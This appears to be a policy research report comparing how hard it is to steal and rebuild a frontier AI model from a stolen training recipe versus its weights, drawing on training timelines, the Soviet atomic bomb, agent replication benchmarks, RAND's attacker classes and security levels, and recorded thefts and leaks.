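Before the final run, a careful thief would train smaller versions of the model and check that their errors fall on the developer's scaling-law curves. Three test runs with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the final run's compute would together take about 11% as long as the final run, if each used the whole cluster efficiently.

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 57 days (just under 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's took 90 to 165 days. Both companies had enough chips to train the model they wanted on a schedule that suited them. A thief with a third as many chips would need three times as long for the same run, so a 100-day run would take most of a year.

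Post-training can be quick. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on 512 chips took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1, or about 12 days in total. OpenAI, by contrast, spent six months adjusting GPT-4 after its main training run, though much of that work was on safety, which a thief could skip. Developers now do far more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did for R1, so 12 days is probably too short for a current model.

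### Adding up the calendar

The table combines these figures into a fast case and a slow one. In both, the thief needs only one final run.

| Step | Fast | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips | 0 days | 122 days | Chips already in place; Colossus |
| Reassembling data | 14 days | 90 days | Guesses |
| Adapting code | 11 days | 90 days | Bun; DeepSeek's delay |
| Small test runs | 6 days | 55 days | One set of three runs; three sets |
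| Final run | 57 days | 165 days | DeepSeek V3; GPT-4.5 (upper estimate) |
| Post-training | 12 days | 180 days | DeepSeek R1; GPT-4 |
| Total, one step at a time | 100 days | 702 days | |
| Total, with overlap | 89 days | 522 days | |

The first three steps can all happen at the same time, because different people can buy chips, collect data and adapt code. The test runs need only working code and some of the chips and data, so a thief could start them before everything has arrived. The final run has to wait for the test results. While it is under way, the thief can practise post-training on an open-weight model, which would shorten the last step. If only the first three steps overlap, the rebuild takes between 3 and 17 months.

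Stolen weights are usable much sooner than a stolen recipe. Someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on 3 March 2023. A week later, a programmer released software that ran it on a laptop, and three days after that, a Stanford team released an instruction-following version of the smallest LLaMA model. Training that version cost less than $600. They could all work from LLaMA's design, which Meta had published. A thief who stole a secret model's weights without the software that runs it might need several more weeks, but that is still far less time than rebuilding takes.

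Followers usually need four to eight months to match a released model without stealing anything, and a slow rebuild from a stolen recipe could take longer. During a pause, followers can't match the new model this way because it hasn't been released.

### What practitioners don't write down

The calendar is based on the assumption that the documents contain everything the thief needs to know. People who study science and technology have good reasons to doubt this. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and every laboratory that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

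Training large models seems to involve the same kind of skill. In 2022 Meta published the logbook from training OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. In about two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times. When the model's error shot up, engineers went back to an earlier copy and made the corrections at each step smaller. Deciding when to do that takes judgement that a page of settings doesn't teach. A developer that stopped before the final run has logbooks like this only for its older models.

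Some of the missing knowledge is about which problems to ignore. In a company video from April 2025, OpenAI staff said that they started training GPT-4.5 with several known problems unsolved. Partway through the run, they traced several seemingly unrelated faults to one rare bug in a basic function that adds up numbers. The team's notes from before the run would have described the faults but not the bug that caused them.

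The same video contains the best evidence that know-how makes a run easy to repeat. One researcher guessed that five to ten people at OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4, whereas GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. But those five to ten people would be OpenAI staff using OpenAI's current software, and they would have tacit knowledge that a thief of documents would lack. A thief could gain some of that knowledge by hiring someone from the developer.

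### What spies saved the Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-studied case of a country building something dangerous from stolen plans. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave Soviet intelligence the American design for a plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. In all, spies in the American bomb programme supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods for separating uranium. In August 1945 the US government also published an official account, the Smyth Report, which indicated which approaches were worth trying.

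The spies could not supply enough plutonium for a bomb. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors to turn it into plutonium, and build a plant to extract the plutonium. Much of the uranium it found was low-grade because Western governments had bought up the best ore. The first Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first production reactor in June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, just over four years after Fuchs handed over the design.

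The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, the stolen material shortened a project of six or seven years to four. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, is less sure that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked it so laboriously, though he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more likely, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but neither view can be tested.

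Britain had about two dozen scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, so it had the tacit knowledge that documents leave out. Yet it tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The British government had started later and spent much less. In this case, at least, a bigger industrial effort mattered more than having people who had done the work before.

Several differences could make rebuilding faster for an AI thief than it was for the Soviet Union, though others could make it slower. Nobody could rent a plutonium reactor, but companies rent out AI chips by the hour, and some possible thieves already own enough. The step that took the Soviet Union most of four years could therefore take an AI thief no time. Software is also easier to copy than machinery. A Soviet engineer with a drawing still had to make the part, while a thief with the same chips as the developer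 can run the stolen code on the first day. An AI thief can also learn a lot from cheap test runs. The Soviet physicists could test components, but testing the whole bomb used up plutonium that had taken years to make.

The Soviet Union, though, had the important advantage of knowing that the plutonium design its spies stole worked. The Americans had tested it in New Mexico in July 1945 and used it on Nagasaki in August. A developer that stops before training has never tested its recipe at full size, so a thief would not have that assurance.

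### A recipe that nobody has tried at full size

A forecast based on scaling laws can fail because a method stops helping at larger sizes, the data turns out worse than the samples, or a fault appears only on tens of thousands of chips. Companies rarely publish such failures, but two have become public.

OpenAI's Orion project was supposed to produce GPT-5. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting months, and that the model fell short of researchers' hopes each time. The team had already seen signs in an earlier test run that training at full size would be slow and expensive. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

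Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth went worse. Meta announced it in April 2025, while still training it, and said it had nearly 2 trillion parameters and already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. By May, according to The Wall Street Journal, engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta delayed it and never released it. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip and AI industries, blamed, among other things, a way of processing long texts that lost track of connections between sections, and changes to the data and design partway through training. It also thought Meta had struggled to scale its research experiments up to a full-size run.

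Both companies had the people who wrote the recipe, along with all their code and data. A thief with only the documents should expect to fail more often. If each attempt at the final run takes four months and has an even chance of working, the thief needs two attempts on average, or eight months, and pays for both. In practice, the odds should improve after each failure, and the thief could abandon a bad run early if its error strayed from the predicted curve.

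However, a model that falls short of expectations can still be dangerous. GPT-4.5 disappointed people who wanted GPT-5, but it was one of the strongest models of its time. If the planned model would have been well above a dangerous level of capability, a botched version might still be above it. If the developer expected the model to be only just dangerous, a thief with an unproven recipe could easily produce one below that level.

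### How well AI agents rebuild from documents

AI agents could supply some of the skill the documents leave out. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested them on a similar task, reproducing AI research from a written description.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a public competition to train a small language model, GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight chips. Competitors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. For each of 19 improvements, the researchers gave an agent the previous record-holder's code and asked it to match the next record. Some agents got no hints. Others got pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified form), a description in ordinary prose, a short paper, or a combination. The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovered:

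score = (old time − agent's time) ÷ (old time − new record)

If a record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it would score 50%.

Without hints, every agent averaged less than 20%. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%, and its best result with all three kinds of hint was 46%. With prose alone, it usually recovered less than 25%. This suggests that code, or anything close to it, would be more useful to a thief than research notes. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to make the complicated changes and broke the code.

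In the experiment most relevant to a thief, Zhao and colleagues made o3-mini build each improvement on its own previous attempt. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. A thief working from incomplete documents would have the same problem, because mistakes in the early steps would spoil the later ones. A thief with the developer's complete, working code would not have to rebuild it step by step.

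*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped divide each paper into items that a grader could mark pass or fail, 8,316 in all. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The o1 agent was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour.

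Human experts reproduced less than half of the graded items in 48 hours, even though the papers were among the best at a leading conference and Starace and colleagues had added clarifications from the authors where details were missing. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, explains that replication is hard because it usually exposes details that the original description left out, so the person replicating the work has to explore much as the original researchers did.

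All of these scores come from models that are now between one and a half and two years old, so they say little about what agents can do today. Newer evidence is mixed:

- Hughes trained a fairly small agent, with 27 billion parameters, specifically to replicate papers. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers that it had not trained on, which suggests that general models still had a lot of room to improve.
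- On PaperBenchX, a newer replication benchmark, ten models all did badly in October 2026, according to 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*. On the same day, 允中 (2026), in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？*, gave a replication rate as low as 13.98%.
- Researchers at Princeton gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of computing credit. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports, but the papers' authors gave its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. It settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed.

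The Princeton agent was good at engineering but poor at judgement, much of which a stolen recipe would supply. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's gain. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what researchers later published. The agents were better at finding the general directions researchers would take than at turning them into specific methods, which a thief with the developer's notes would already have.

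### Choosing the next experiment

When the documents leave something out, the thief has to decide which experiments to run to work it out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight typical AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The tested model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same one in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts were also recruited, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

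Each model's score is its compute multiplier relative to the expert, so a score of 1 means matching the expert. GPT-4 scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only about every 15 months.

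None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. This lack of novelty would hold back a company trying to overtake the leaders, but it matters less to a thief who has stolen the new components. The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck, which is a more serious weakness. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied when nothing changed, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A thief who made this mistake in small test runs could carry a useless or harmful change into the final run.

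Models also seemed to do worse without a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The developer's scaling-law curves would give a thief a clear measure.

None of these experiments comes close to the size of a frontier training run. The speedrunning agents used eight chips, and the agents in PaperBench and TasteVal used one. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. No public benchmark tests whether an agent can keep a run like that going. The evaluation group METR warns in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that AI's research abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

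Even very good agents would shorten only part of the rebuild. If they made the slow thief's test runs 2.3 times as efficient, the runs would take 24 days instead of 55, but the whole rebuild would be only 6% shorter. Agents could save more time by adapting the code faster, but only if the thief isn't still waiting for chips. They could save the most by getting the final run right the first time, since every failed attempt adds months. Once that run has started, its length depends mainly on how many chips the thief has.

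## How hard each is to steal and to guard

A recipe is probably easier to steal than a model's weights because it is spread over source code, documents, conversations and the memories of the people who wrote it. The weights are one very large file, which a developer can keep on guarded servers.

### A large file and a scattered recipe

The size of a weights file helps the defender. To get 2 terabytes out of a data centre within a month, a thief has to send an average of about 0.8 megabytes per second. The developer can cap outgoing traffic or look for unexplained transfers. A thief can shrink the file first by storing the weights less precisely, but it will still be very large.

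Under RAND's 2024 framework for securing model weights, developers should keep weights off laptops from the second of five security levels up, which rules out many kinds of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone could confine a training recipe in the same way, because researchers need to read and discuss it to do their jobs.

In practice, weights haven't always been well confined. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach the highest security level. In a May 2025 talk, she said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She guessed that most frontier developers were then finishing the second level and moving towards the third. A model that serves customers also has to be stored on many servers. A developer that trained a dangerous model and never released it could keep the weights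 in far fewer places, so they would be easier to guard than those of a commercial product.

A developer is also more likely to notice the theft of weights than of a recipe. Moving a file that large leaves traces in network logs, but a researcher who remembers how the data mixture works can explain it to a new employer without touching a computer.

### Who might steal a recipe, and how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which attack routes each class of attacker could manage and how well various defences would work. The RAND team took the five attacker classes from their earlier work on weights.

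| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist groups, company insiders |
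| 4 | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists for several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

Insiders are in class 3 even though they usually have little money, because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal gang. Each class has a matching security level. A developer at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in class 3. The assurance is weaker at level 5, the highest, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the top-priority attacks by the strongest states.

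These budgets are small compared with the cost of developing a recipe. OpenAI's exploratory spending in 2024 was about $4.5 billion, or 450 times the budget of a class 4 operation. The leading states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year.

The RAND team lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, suppliers, physical break-ins and human sources (people whom an attacker persuades, pays, threatens or plants). Thirty-eight come from the framework for weights. Most of the six new ones exist because people can see, hear and repeat an insight. Somebody might record a meeting, read a screen, or draw an employee into a friendly technical conversation.

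The experts worried most about human sources, both spies and employees who give something away by accident at a conference or a party. They thought even a hobbyist could use several of the routes, including badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Three of the 20 experts specialised in human-source attacks and only one in AI research, so the group knew more about how spies work than about which parts of a recipe would be most useful to them. Hacking may also be a bigger part of the problem now, because two closed models made large jumps in cyber ability nearly a year after the workshop.

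### Compartmentalisation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means letting each person see only the parts of the know-how they need. They illustrate it with FrontierOrg, the imaginary company where a colleague answers a data researcher's question by pasting the whole recipe into a shared chat channel. The table shows what would happen instead at each security level.

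| Level | How she gets her answer | What a thief gets by taking over her account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the training team's files herself | The full recipe, and other teams' work |
| 2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's work |
| 3 | An authorised colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | The same, but unusual requests set off an alert |
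| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, but a leaked copy can be traced to her |
| 5 | Staff carry the summary between separate buildings, and she doesn't know who wrote it | The same, and the thief needs a new operation to reach the other team |

Level 2 relies on managers' judgement, and level 3 adds formal rules and software to enforce them. At level 4 each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so someone who takes over all of one team's servers still can't read another team's files.

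Compartments protect a whole recipe much better than they protect any single idea in it. Suppose a developer divides its recipe into five compartments, and a foreign intelligence service has an even chance of recruiting someone in each. If the chances are independent, the service has about a 3% chance of getting all five parts and a 97% chance of getting at least one.

The final training run makes this harder, because somebody has to put the parts together. Under Level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The RAND team admit that this is particularly difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

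### What the top levels demand of staff

At level 4, the company reviews what staff publish and post on social media, restricts their foreign travel and requires them to report certain relationships. Staff have to take holidays and rotate duties, partly so that colleagues can spot anything odd while they are away. They can work remotely only from approved places, and they go through checks when they leave a secure area. They also can't use AI coding assistants that run outside the company's systems, though a frontier developer could run its own models locally instead.

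At Level 5, staff may not work on insights remotely or discuss them outside approved areas, even in private conversation. They need a government security clearance or equivalent, and may have to limit their travel and live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the buildings alone could take years to construct and approve.

Thiergart thinks parts of this would not work for the AI industry. Many technical staff at American developers aren't US citizens, and she considers the government's clearance process too slow. She also says the extreme compartmentalisation common in government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

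The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify strong protection, though both sides generally accepted that such protection would be expensive and was necessary for security. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for protection against states.

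Left to themselves, developers will probably spend too little on protecting the most dangerous insights. If tight security slowed research by a fifth, a company with OpenAI's 2024 budget would lose about $0.9 billion a year in exploratory spending. The company would bear that whole cost, but if someone used a stolen recipe to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Guarding a recipe during a pause

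A pause should make some security measures easier to adopt, though this is an inference. Nobody needs to combine the whole recipe while the final run is on hold, so the developer could encrypt the final design, the scaling-law fits and the experiment logs, and keep them on an isolated machine that takes two people to open. Any slowdown from these measures would also matter less if the developer had already decided to wait, especially if its competitors were waiting too.

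A pause would do less to reduce the productivity lost to security if research continued, as it has at Anthropic. Researchers need the results of the last experiments to run the next ones, so locking those results away would reduce productivity as much as it did before the pause. A delay of six weeks is also far too short to build level 5 facilities, but it might be long enough to restrict who can read which files and to tighten the procedures for people who leave.

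A pause probably increases the risk from departing staff, because some may leave for a competitor that is still training, although this is also inference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. But a pause might also keep some people who would have resigned if the company had trained a dangerous model. One departing researcher usually takes only part of the recipe, but a competitor that hired people from several teams could reconstruct much of it.

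The law offers limited help. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. AI companies are instead suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. A lawsuit may discourage others or stop a competitor from using what it received, but it usually comes after someone has taken the secret. It would achieve little against someone who had taken the recipe to a country that ignores American courts.

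### A kilobyte against two terabytes

An often-cited comparison of the two targets comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027. AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over most AI research within about two years. *Security Forecast* defines the theft of algorithmic secrets very strictly. The target is the most useful 10 kilobytes, in plain text, of everything sensitive that a developer has learned in the past month, and a thief succeeds by getting more than 1 kilobyte of it, or about 170 words. Dean puts a frontier model's weights at about 2 terabytes.

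Dean says that stealing secrets therefore takes around a million times less bandwidth, but these figures give a factor of two billion. Either way, limits on outgoing traffic can't stop someone from sending 170 words.

Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. The forecast assumes, based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, that about 0.5% of such people, or five in 1,000, are leaking information to a rival country. If each person's chance is independent, a company that cut access to 200 people would still have a 63% chance of employing at least one leaker, and a 39% chance if it cut access to 100. In the forecast, the leading American company doesn't reach the top security level for its secrets until 2028, after AI has replaced enough researchers for it to manage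 with about 100 trusted people.

The 1-kilobyte definition suits someone who already has a research programme and wants to keep up with the leader, but it understates what a thief has to take to rebuild a model. DeepSeek's formula for scoring answers fits on one line, but DeepSeek still needed code, data and a strong base model to turn it into R1. The table compares some larger targets with the weights.

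| Target | Approximate size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One secret, as Dean defines it | 1 kilobyte | One two-billionth |
| Training code of 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | One millionth |
| 2,000 pages of notes, as plain text | 6 megabytes | One 330,000th |
| Frontier weights | 2 terabytes | 1 |
| FineWeb, the public collection of web text | 44 terabytes | 22 times |

The figure for code assumes 40 characters a line, and the figure for notes assumes 3,000 characters a page. On these figures, Dean's factor of a million is about right for a working training pipeline, but not for the secret as defined. The code and notes together would easily fit on any phone. A developer's raw data could be harder to move than its weights, but a thief can collect most ordinary web text without stealing it.

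A complete recipe is still harder to steal than these sizes suggest, because the thief has to find all the parts. Someone with broad access to the developer's files could copy most of them in an afternoon. If the developer divides access into compartments, the thief will probably get only some of the parts and have to repeat the experiments behind the rest. Good security can make a stolen recipe more expensive to use even when it doesn't prevent the theft.

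### Recorded thefts and leaks

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied a lot of material but seems to have achieved little with it. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He later founded his own company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. There is no public evidence that he built one.

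The judge who upheld former Google engineer Ding's January 2026 conviction for stealing trade secrets called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October the US government sanctioned Ding's company, a Chinese investment firm and three entities linked to it. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case shows how much an insider can take from a company with strong security, even without much skill. But Ding mostly took plans for chips and data centres, so the case is weak evidence of how useful a stolen training recipe would be.

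In another case, in October 2026, the US government charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no permission to attend meetings there, and executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and product plans. OpenAI found the device about two days after he allegedly installed it. Its contents were encrypted, and what it recorded is not publicly known.

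Prosecutors also say that the engineer uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They allege that he had Saudi backing (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*). No court has tried the case. A judge released the engineer on bond in November, and his lawyer says he looks forward to defending him (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). If the allegations are true, they support the intelligence experts at RAND's workshop who wanted developers to protect rooms as well as computers.

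Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI claimed that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars in research, but its complaint did not show that OpenAI had received or used them.

A developer can leak its own secrets without any theft. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. Copies spread within hours, and programmers began rebuilding the tool in other languages. The code showed how Anthropic gets more out of a finished model, which RAND counts as an insight, but it didn't include Claude's weights or the recipe for training them.

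The theft from the training-data contractor Mercor, at about the same time, shows that size alone does not keep a file safe. The hackers took four terabytes, twice Dean's figure for a frontier model's weights. A frontier developer, though, probably watches its outgoing traffic more carefully than a contractor does. It isn't publicly known whether anyone has trained a model on the stolen data.

No one is publicly known to have stolen a leading developer's best weights. The weights that have leaked belonged to less capable models and got out through people who had legitimate copies. Someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online in 2023 after Meta had given it to outside researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

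The public record fits the view that recipes are easier to steal than weights, but it is a poor guide to how often either is stolen. Most court cases involve people who copied files. Someone who memorised a few important results and explained them to a new employer would leave very little evidence, and a state that had stolen a frontier model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.
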